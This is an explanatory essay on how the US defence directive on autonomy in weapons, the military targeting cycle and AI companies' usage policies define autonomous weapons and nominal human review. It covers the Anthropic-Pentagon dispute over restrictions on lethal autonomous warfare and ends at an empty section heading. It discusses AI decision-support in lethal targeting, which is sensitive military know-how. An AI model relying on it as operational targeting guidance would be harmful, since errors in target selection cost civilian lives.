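# How usage policies define autonomous weapons, and when human review is only nominal

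## What people and machines do in choosing a target

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without any further human decision once someone has activated it. Governments have debated such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The US Department of Defense has a directive on them, and some companies that sell AI models to armed forces now restrict them in their terms. Much of the AI now used in war is in decision-support systems, which search surveillance data for possible targets, rank them and present them to a person, who approves or rejects the attack. Whether a rule about autonomous weapons covers these systems depends on how the rule defines autonomy. It also depends largely on how much that person can really decide.

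### The targeting cycle

An attack comes late in a long staff process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for planners and commanders, describes the US military's version. The commander sets objectives, and staff study the enemy for things worth striking. Staff then nominate targets, which means proposing people, buildings or objects for attack. The commander approves, changes or rejects the list.

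Units carry out the attacks in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. For a target already on the commander's list, staff mostly use the steps to confirm earlier decisions, though the attack can still be cancelled. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff have to make the whole decision quickly, within the six steps.

Finding a target starts with a detection, perhaps from a drone's camera or a special forces team. An analyst decides whether what was detected is a potential target, needs a longer look, or is of no interest. Staff discard detections of no interest or add them to the no-strike list. Software now does a lot of this sifting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) describes systems that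 build target lists by correlation. If the data on someone's daily habits resemble the data on people already under suspicion, the system can flag that person too. An analyst who works from such a list sees what the software ranked highly and may never see what it left out.

Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Staff point more sensors at it, confirm its identity, refine the coordinates until they are precise enough for a weapon, and estimate how long the target will stay exposed. Software can merge the sources, for example by matching a radio signal to a vehicle on video. A person still has to judge whether the match is right, and precise coordinates don't help with that because they can be for the wrong building.

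Tracking, or keeping the target in view, is the step that suits machines best. If the track breaks, staff have to fix the target's location again and may have to find the target again. Software can follow an object from one video frame to the next, or use phone location data to alert an operator when a chosen person reaches a chosen place. People decide which sensors to assign and whether the object on the screen is still the one they started with.

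Most of the judgment falls in the step that the manual also calls "target". Operations staff check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). They estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon, and take the proposal to someone with the authority to approve it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that this can be slow because there are so many requirements to satisfy. Software can speed up nearly every part of it. It can map nearby infrastructure for the civilian harm estimate and suggest which weapon to use, and Blanchard and Bruun mention a US startup that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Under the manual, though, the decision may not rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process" where a strike might kill or injure civilians.

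In the engage step, a crew or launcher receives an order to attack. The crew keeps checking the target's identity before and during the attack in case something has changed. Software in the weapon may steer it through the last stretch of flight towards a target that a person picked. In an autonomous weapon, the software also picks the target.

The last step in the cycle is assessment. Analysts look at what the weapon hit and how much damage it did, and may recommend another strike. Software can compare images from before and after the attack, and people decide whether it achieved what the commander wanted.

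In a manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the find, fix, track and assess steps as heavy on sensors, and the target and engage steps as heavy on labour and decisions. If software speeds up only the sensor work, more candidate targets reach the approval step, with no more people there to review them. The cycle was also being shortened before current AI. The Joint Chiefs note that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out every step except assessment, with a "much abbreviated" approval process.

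### Software in a weapon and software on a desk

People decide in advance what type of object an autonomous weapon may attack, and perhaps where and for how long. The weapon later carries out that general decision by selecting a particular object to attack. With decision-support software, a person chooses the particular target, using the software's description of what is there, its forecast of what the enemy will do, or its recommendation to strike.

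If software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the mistake leads to an attack in an autonomous weapon unless something interrupts it, whereas in a decision-support system it does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that the safeguards for an autonomous weapon are limits on its targets, area and running time, plus a way to switch it off, while the safety of decision support depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

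The use of AI does not distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support tools. Some classifications count landmines, which contain no AI, as autonomous weapons. In 2018, before language models arrived, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff classed automated targeting tools as "decision support technology" and, in the same appendix, warned staff against the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise.

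The boundary can also move without any change to the software. Some experimental programmes have connected decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that the AI cues a weapon automatically. As more of these connections are made, fewer steps separate a recommendation from a strike.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomy usually describe the human's place relative to a "loop", meaning the repeated cycle of finding, deciding and attacking.

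A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it dives onto a target and explodes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators of earlier versions largely flew the drone themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. The onboard guidance could then keep the drone on the selected target even if the radio link failed.

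A human on the loop can watch and stop attacks but need not approve them. The US Patriot air-defence missile system works this way in its "auto-fire" mode, engaging incoming targets by itself while the crew supervises. Patriot also has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, so its category depends on which mode is in use.

People are out of the loop when they have no part in what a weapon does after it is activated. The landmine is a familiar example, since the person who buried it may be miles away or dead when it goes off. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, is closer to the weapons people now worry about because it searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys the ones it finds.

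These terms describe how people use a weapon at least as much as how engineers built it. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts the human back in the loop. The terms also don't describe how well a person does the job, so someone who studied a target for two days and someone who glanced at it both count as in the loop.

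### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that decision. They may use software to help. Three of the duties require judgment in nearly every attack.

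Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and never at civilians or civilian objects. A building counts as a military objective only if, at the time of the attack, it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A school can be a lawful target while enemy troops are inside and become an unlawful one after they leave. The person who approves the strike therefore needs to know what the building is being used for now and how old that information is. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop.

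Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. To judge that, someone has to estimate who is likely to be nearby at that hour, what the weapon will do to the surroundings, and how much the strike would help the campaign. Software can help with the first two estimates. But civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so a person has to weigh one against the other.

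The duty to take precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and reduce harm to civilians, to give warning where civilians are present unless the attack depends on surprise, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a lawful one. To meet this duty, a person must know which checks have been made and which are missing, and must have the power to stop the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately cuts the time for verification cannot then cite lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

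The two kinds of software make these duties harder to meet at different points. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment beforehand, and the facts may change while the weapon is still searching for a target. With decision support, a person can make the assessment right before the strike. Blanchard and Bruun identify over-reliance as the problem here, since the person may be judging information that the software has already filtered.

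### How a usage policy binds an army

A usage policy is a company's rules for what customers may do with its AI models, set out in published terms or a negotiated contract. In an expert comment on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the University of Oxford (2026) described such policies as private firms' attempt to set limits where clear institutional frameworks are missing.

How firmly a usage policy binds the military depends on how the military bought the model. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman describes the main types of purchase in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An agency that buys a model as ordinary commercial software starts from the seller's standard terms, including the usage policy. It can ask for wider rights, but the seller has to agree and will often want more money. "Other transaction"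 agreements, which the Pentagon uses for research and prototypes, are exempt from the standard federal procurement rules and contain whatever the two sides negotiate. In 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

A company has limited power to enforce its usage terms. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that when a use is disputed, the government is the first to interpret the terms and often the only one. The company can bring a dispute, but a ruling may take months or years, and under ordinary federal contracts the remedy is usually money. It can also withdraw the model if the contract allows, but by then the use has already happened. Technical controls, such as filters on a model that runs only in the company's own cloud, are more likely to stop a use in advance.

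Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified networks inside Maven, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, and was reportedly generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. When soldiers use a model through another company's platform, the developer's own agreement with the government may not determine how they use it.

A usage policy applies only to what its wording covers. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues observe in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons might still allow its model to be used in targeting systems where a human approves the attack, even if that human's oversight is poor.

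### Nominal review

Nominal review is an approval step at which the person lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. An officer with an hour to spare and full authority to refuse cannot catch a misidentified house if the screen shows only an address and a confidence score. Another officer may have all the imagery but too little time to study it, because forty more targets are due before noon. Blanchard and Bruun describe the extreme case as decision support that has become a de facto autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves what the system recommends.

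Approval rates alone do not show whether human review is nominal. A reviewer who accepts every nomination may be approving them without scrutiny, or the nominations may be very good. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the reviewer could have spotted a bad nomination and whether a refusal would have stopped the strike. Rules that require only a human in the loop can be met even if neither is true.

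## How the US directive on autonomous weapons draws its lines

Directive 3000.09 is the policy on autonomy in weapons at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It binds people inside the department, from the offices that buy weapons to the commanders who use them, and some AI companies' contracts now refer to it.

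When someone proposes a weapon, officials ask whether the US directive covers it, which definition it meets, and whether its intended use exempts it from review by three senior officials. A weapon that needs this review has to pass it twice, once before formal development and again before troops get the weapon.

### What the directive covers

The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It also covers non-lethal force, so it applies to a jammer that picks its own targets.

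The directive excludes unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance and munitions that an operator steers by hand. These don't choose targets in any meaningful sense, so excluding them changes little. Excluding mines matters more, because no person decides when a mine goes off. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones.

In 2023 the Pentagon added another exclusion to its directive, for autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) does not include it. How much this excludes depends on what "weapon system" means, and the glossary only refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms for a definition. A program that ranks targets on an analyst's screen may well fall outside the directive.

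### Three definitions

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it can both select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A missile that homes in on a ship a person selected doesn't meet this definition, because it only engages the target. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, seems to meet it. According to Just Security, the V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

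An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. The definition sets no minimum time for the operator to react.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended" to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach, as long as the operator still decides which targets to select. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 is probably an example. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software on each drone could prioritise targets and continue after the radio signal dropped.

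The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. A ship's crew picks an enemy vessel on radar and fires towards it. Minutes later, the missile's seeker switches on and the missile homes in on what it finds, without anyone confirming that this is the right vessel. The missile still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected target. Its category therefore depends partly on how people fire it. The same missile sent into a crowded strait on an old radar fix would be hard to classify as semi-autonomous.

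The directive also defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do, but semi-autonomous weapons by what people *intend* them to do. A drone that could carry out a whole attack by itself, but whose unit always asks a person first, seems to meet both definitions. The Pentagon partly addresses this overlap by reviewing any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as an autonomous one. It also forbids commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval. But the directive's "modes" also depend on what people intend, and Just Security points out that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons capable of autonomous attacks in the semi-autonomous category.

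Outsiders can't easily check what a weapon's operator chose to leave to the software, because the wreckage doesn't show it. In 2021 a UN report described the possible autonomous use of Kargu-2 drones against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputed that and says a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

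### What counts as selecting a target

All three definitions depend on the word "select", which the Pentagon redefined in 2023. The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target or specific group of targets "is to be engaged". The 2023 version defined it as the "identification" of a target or group "for engagement".

Under the 2012 wording, selecting a target clearly means deciding to attack it. The 2023 wording may mean the same thing, since picking out a target for attack is hard to separate from deciding to attack it. However, the same glossary lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify *potential targets* by itself, while an operator must identify a *target for engagement*.

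A drone might draw a box around a truck and prompt an operator to approve a strike. Under the 2012 wording, the operator who presses the button has made the determination, so the drone is semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 wording, someone could argue that the drone identified the truck for engagement and the operator merely allowed the attack. I doubt many Pentagon lawyers would read it that way, because the definition of semi-autonomous weapons expressly allows software to cue targets to an operator.

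The Pentagon probably did not mean to move the line. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, described the revision as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The Pentagon also dropped "human" from "human operator" in these definitions, but both glossaries define an operator as a person, so the change is less alarming than it looks.

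### The tank formation that scatters

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group" rather than each target. The Pentagon left that phrase undefined in 2012, but the 2023 glossary defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. The glossary explicitly excludes general classes and types of target, such as one model of tank, although Just Security treats the exclusion of broad classes as something readers must infer from the word "particular". A weapon ordered to destroy the six tanks by the bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if ordered to destroy any tank of that model in the valley.

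In Just Security's harder case, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

The drones may arguably still pursue the tanks if something has tracked each one continuously, because they are the same tanks an operator selected. Otherwise, the drones have only a description of the tanks and their rough last position. A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the formation could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres. Drones that search that area for anything resembling the original tanks are looking for a type of target, which the glossary rules out.

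Drawing a boundary around the search area does not fix this, because the area may contain another unit's tanks or captured tanks now used by friendly forces. The rule for homing missiles suggests a better test, which is how likely the weapon is to find only what the operator selected. That likelihood falls as the information ages and the search area grows, and the directive sets no threshold for it.

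Another provision helps a little by requiring weapons in both categories to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request more input. A cautious designer could make the swarm request input again once the formation breaks up, but the request won't get through if the enemy is jamming the radio link. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform had to be designed so that, if it lost communications, it would not attack targets that no authorised person had selected. A weapon without that safeguard needed senior approval. The Pentagon left this rule out in 2023, but a weapon without the safeguard would now presumably count as autonomous and still go to senior review.

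Just Security adds that if the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

Every weapon in scope needs testing, operator training and a legal review. The senior review comes on top of that, and four kinds of weapon are exempt from it:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which people intend them to work autonomously.
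- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against attacks that come too fast or in too large a number. They may target only materiel, which means equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

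In 2023, the Pentagon added the exemption for defending drones and extended the exemption for defending bases to networked weapons that are not at the base. The 2012 defensive exemption excluded "selecting humans as targets", and the current limit to materiel has roughly the same effect. People could still be hurt, because an attacking aircraft counts as materiel and may have a crew.

Applied to some familiar cases, and assuming that no earlier approval covers the weapon, the rules seem to come out as follows.

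| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a ship the crew picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Air-defence battery in automatic mode, protecting a base from incoming missiles | Operator-supervised | No |
| Automatic gun set to fire at people who approach a base | Operator-supervised, if someone can stop it in time | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any radar it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
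| Jammer that picks which enemy radar to jam | Autonomous | No |
| Landmine | Out of scope | No |

The organisation developing a weapon is the first to decide how to classify it. It must submit the weapon for review if approval is required, and Pentagon acquisition rules are supposed to make it document any exemption it claims. If it is unsure whether a weapon needs review, it can ask a working group that the Pentagon set up in the 2023 revision of the directive. A programme office that mistakenly classifies its drone as semi-autonomous might never submit it to the three senior officials.

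### What the reviewers check

The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

At the development stage, reviewers check the design and the plans. The weapon must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, stay within the intended time and area, and account for risks to anything that is not a target. Reviewers also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the fielding stage, they look for results from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the weapon. Operators must be trained and understand the controls, and the legal review must be complete. Engineers must have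 shown that they can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its data, surroundings or use that could cause failures.

Approval covers a particular weapon for particular uses. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings, it may need both approvals again. This matters for AI because a software update can change how a weapon chooses targets while its hardware stays the same. But the directive does not define "substantially", so somebody has to judge whether an update changes the weapon enough to need new approval.

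For weapons that use AI, reviewers must also check that the weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and its strategy for responsible AI. There are signs that this part of the review is weak in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey suggests that reviewers may receive projects whose developers have given these requirements little thought. It does not show that reviewers approved anything improperly, because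 some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. In 2012 the Pentagon specified that such a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but it covers only the senior-review requirements. A separate paragraph still requires the military services to review the legality of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire.

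*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces the reporting duties that Congress has added through the annual defence authorisation acts. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and, until the end of 2029, report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Since the act for fiscal year 2026, it must also notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues see a gap because the Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period.

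### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Even a weapon that searches for and attacks people without supervision could go ahead under the directive if it was lawful and the reviewers approved it.

The directive also does not require a human in the loop. It defines a class of weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how to get them approved, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every attack. Pentagon officials have sometimes suggested otherwise. In 2026 a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

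The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this means judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A person might study the area, decide to launch the weapon and leave the rest to it.

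US officials left the standard open on purpose. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. This is reasonable, because a single rule would be too strict for some situations or too loose for others. If missiles are seconds away from a ship, waiting for a sailor to approve each interception may get everyone killed. It is safer for the captain to decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and which part of the sky it may cover. But if a drone is looking for enemy trucks in a town where civilians drive the same trucks, a decision made an hour earlier is much less useful.

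That flexibility leaves the standard without a minimum. If the three reviewers agree that a decision at launch is enough for the truck-hunting drone, it meets the standard, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons. The limits on time and area and the duty to account for risks to non-targets narrow their choice somewhat. People who use these weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

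The standard also applies to what a weapon's design *allows*. Services must train operators to exercise judgment, but a semi-autonomous weapon remains semi-autonomous however briefly its operator looks at the target. The directive sets no minimum time for selecting a target and does not list the evidence an operator must see. Its closest requirements are for the controls, which must be readily understandable, show clearly which actions the operator and the system will each perform, and give feedback on the system's status. Such controls would help an operator notice that a drone has switched modes, but not that it has selected the wrong house. The directive also calls for data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit, but it does not require the operator to check them before each attack.

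### A ban, or a review process

Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, thinks the directive falls well short of what is needed. It does fall well short as a substitute for a ban, because the officials who approve the weapons work for the department that wants them, another official can waive the review, and the department can rewrite the policy.

Paul Scharre, who worked on the 2012 directive at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that under the original version, people who wanted a review did not necessarily know whom to ask or how to start. In his view, the 2023 revision supplied "the mechanics to actually execute these review processes". An official account on the website of DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, presents the senior review as an addition to the testing and oversight that all weapons go through.

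Scharre's description fits the directive's text better than "ban" or "moratorium" does. But it doesn't resolve Human Rights Watch's complaint, because a review process can work as designed and still approve weapons that the organisation thinks nobody should build. It is not publicly known whether this has happened. Just Security found no reports that the US military has authorised offensive fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not.

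### The January 2026 strategy memo

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office issued a new AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three memos that day that set an "AI-first" agenda for the department. The strategy centers on American military dominance in AI (Department of War, 2026). Human Rights Watch has claimed that the strategy dropped the requirement for human judgment.

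The strategy memo gives human judgment little or no place, but it does not appear to have formally ended the directive's requirement for it. A defense secretary could override the directive, but officials did not act afterwards as though Hegseth had. The official who spoke to NOTUS months later cited the directive as current policy. In June the president ordered the Pentagon to update it. In July Basumallik and colleagues, who quote the memo at some length on speed, still described the human-judgment standard as part of the directive in force.

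The memo may still have weakened the requirement in practice. Basumallik and colleagues quote its line that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and read it as putting speed above nearly everything else. The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the board's authority, taken literally, would let it set aside the senior review without the deputy secretary's waiver. The board could not remove the duty to notify Congress of waivers, because that duty is in a statute.

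### The update ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public, so people outside the government can't tell what, if anything, has changed.

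The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. In 2023 it briefed reporters and put out a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which presented the revision as evidence of its commitment to transparency, so the lack of an announcement this time is weak evidence that there is no new version. If there is one, the law on changes to the directive entitles the defence committees in Congress to a briefing on it.

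The order gives some idea of what the White House wants from the update, which must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of faster AI adoption, fewer barriers to deployment, and reliable, controllable systems. The memorandum also has clauses on companies that supply AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

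The memorandum never mentions human judgment. Its nearest equivalent is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition. If the Pentagon replaced the present standard with controllability, the emphasis would move from judgment about using force to the ability to correct a system already running. The memorandum doesn't require this change, and the Pentagon could keep the present standard and add controllability to it.

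Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would change the policy before thinking through the consequences. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to codify the human role in decisions about force, and bills that would do something similar are pending.

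On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with "service-like authorities", to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of drones and robots. The team setting it up wants it to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The 2023 directive covers every combatant command, but it makes the military services, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities responsible for submitting new weapons for senior review. If the new command develops its own weapons, the Pentagon will have to decide who submits them.

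## What AI companies' policies and contracts forbid

Directive 3000.09 binds people inside the Pentagon. A company that sells AI models to the Pentagon can add its own limits in its public usage policy or in a negotiated contract. The big US developers' public policies restrict weapons or harmful decisions in broad terms and barely mention autonomy. The Pentagon contracts whose terms are known allow much more, and their limits on weapons depend on what counts as autonomous.

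### The public policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, bars customers from building or running software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bars them from putting weapons on drones. A clause on surveillance bars them from using the company's models for "battlefield management". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) preserves the wording from spring 2026, which more generally banned developing "weaponization and delivery processes".

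The weapons rule mentions autonomy only where it bars customers from arming "any unmanned or autonomous platforms", and it doesn't define "autonomous". Its ban on targeting software, such as a program that ranks buildings for an air force to bomb, applies whether or not a person approves each attack. Read literally, the policy rules out most of the decision-support systems that armies now use.

Armies can negotiate exceptions, however. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with some government customers that "tailor use restrictions" to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the contract and its safeguards adequate.

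The same policy's rules for high-risk decisions come fairly close to describing real review. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, "with the authority to change or modify it". That person needs enough training or experience to evaluate the recommendation. If a model controls dangerous equipment without approval for each action, someone qualified must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the model.

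These rules cover eleven kinds of decision, including loans, insurance claims, medical treatment and job applications. None of them is military, presumably because the weapons ban already excludes targeting. But once a government contract lifts that ban, the public policy sets no standard for reviewing a target. Even for the decisions the rules cover, Anthropic does not define "meaningfully" or set a minimum time for the review.

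The other companies' public policies have been less specific. OpenAI dropped a ban on military uses in January 2024. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibited developing or using weapons, and required human review when AI automates high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including national security. In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles to remove a pledge not to build weapons. Its December 2024 policy on generative AI required human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as employment and housing. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services required appropriate human oversight of decisions that could injure someone. Elon Musk's xAI prohibited critically harming human life and developing weapons of mass destruction.

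These four companies revise their pages often, so the current wording may differ from the versions described here. None of those versions defined autonomy. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft required a person to review, supervise or oversee certain decisions, but quickly clicking to approve a decision might count as any of the three.

### What Anthropic refused to sell

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed a restriction much narrower than the one in Anthropic's public policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

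In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January then required an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

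The directive does not use the term "lethal autonomous warfare", and the public record contains no agreed definition of it. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead referred to "fully autonomous weapons", which he said take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He did not object to them in principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

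The word "entirely" makes Amodei's category narrower than the one in the Pentagon's directive. If a weapon picks and attacks its own targets while a soldier watches with a stop button, the directive counts it as autonomous. Under Amodei's description it may not be *fully* autonomous, because the soldier is still on the loop. The Congressional Research Service's reading is similarly narrow. It equates the directive's definition with having a human out of the loop, although the directive also counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

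Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied in February that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* also reports that the Pentagon does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes.

"Human involvement" requires much less than a human in the loop, so the two sides agree less than this suggests. A commander who sends a drone into a valley is involved in the attack, even if the drone then chooses its own targets. Under the directive, that decision to launch can satisfy the requirement for human judgment. The Pentagon could therefore keep Parnell's word and still field a weapon that Anthropic had refused to power.

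The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of April, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Claude's reported role in the Iran campaign was in targeting software. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded drafts for three months and seem to have come close to agreeing on wording. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

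Anthropic and the Pentagon probably found it harder to agree on who would decide doubtful cases. Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

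On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

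### Two court rulings

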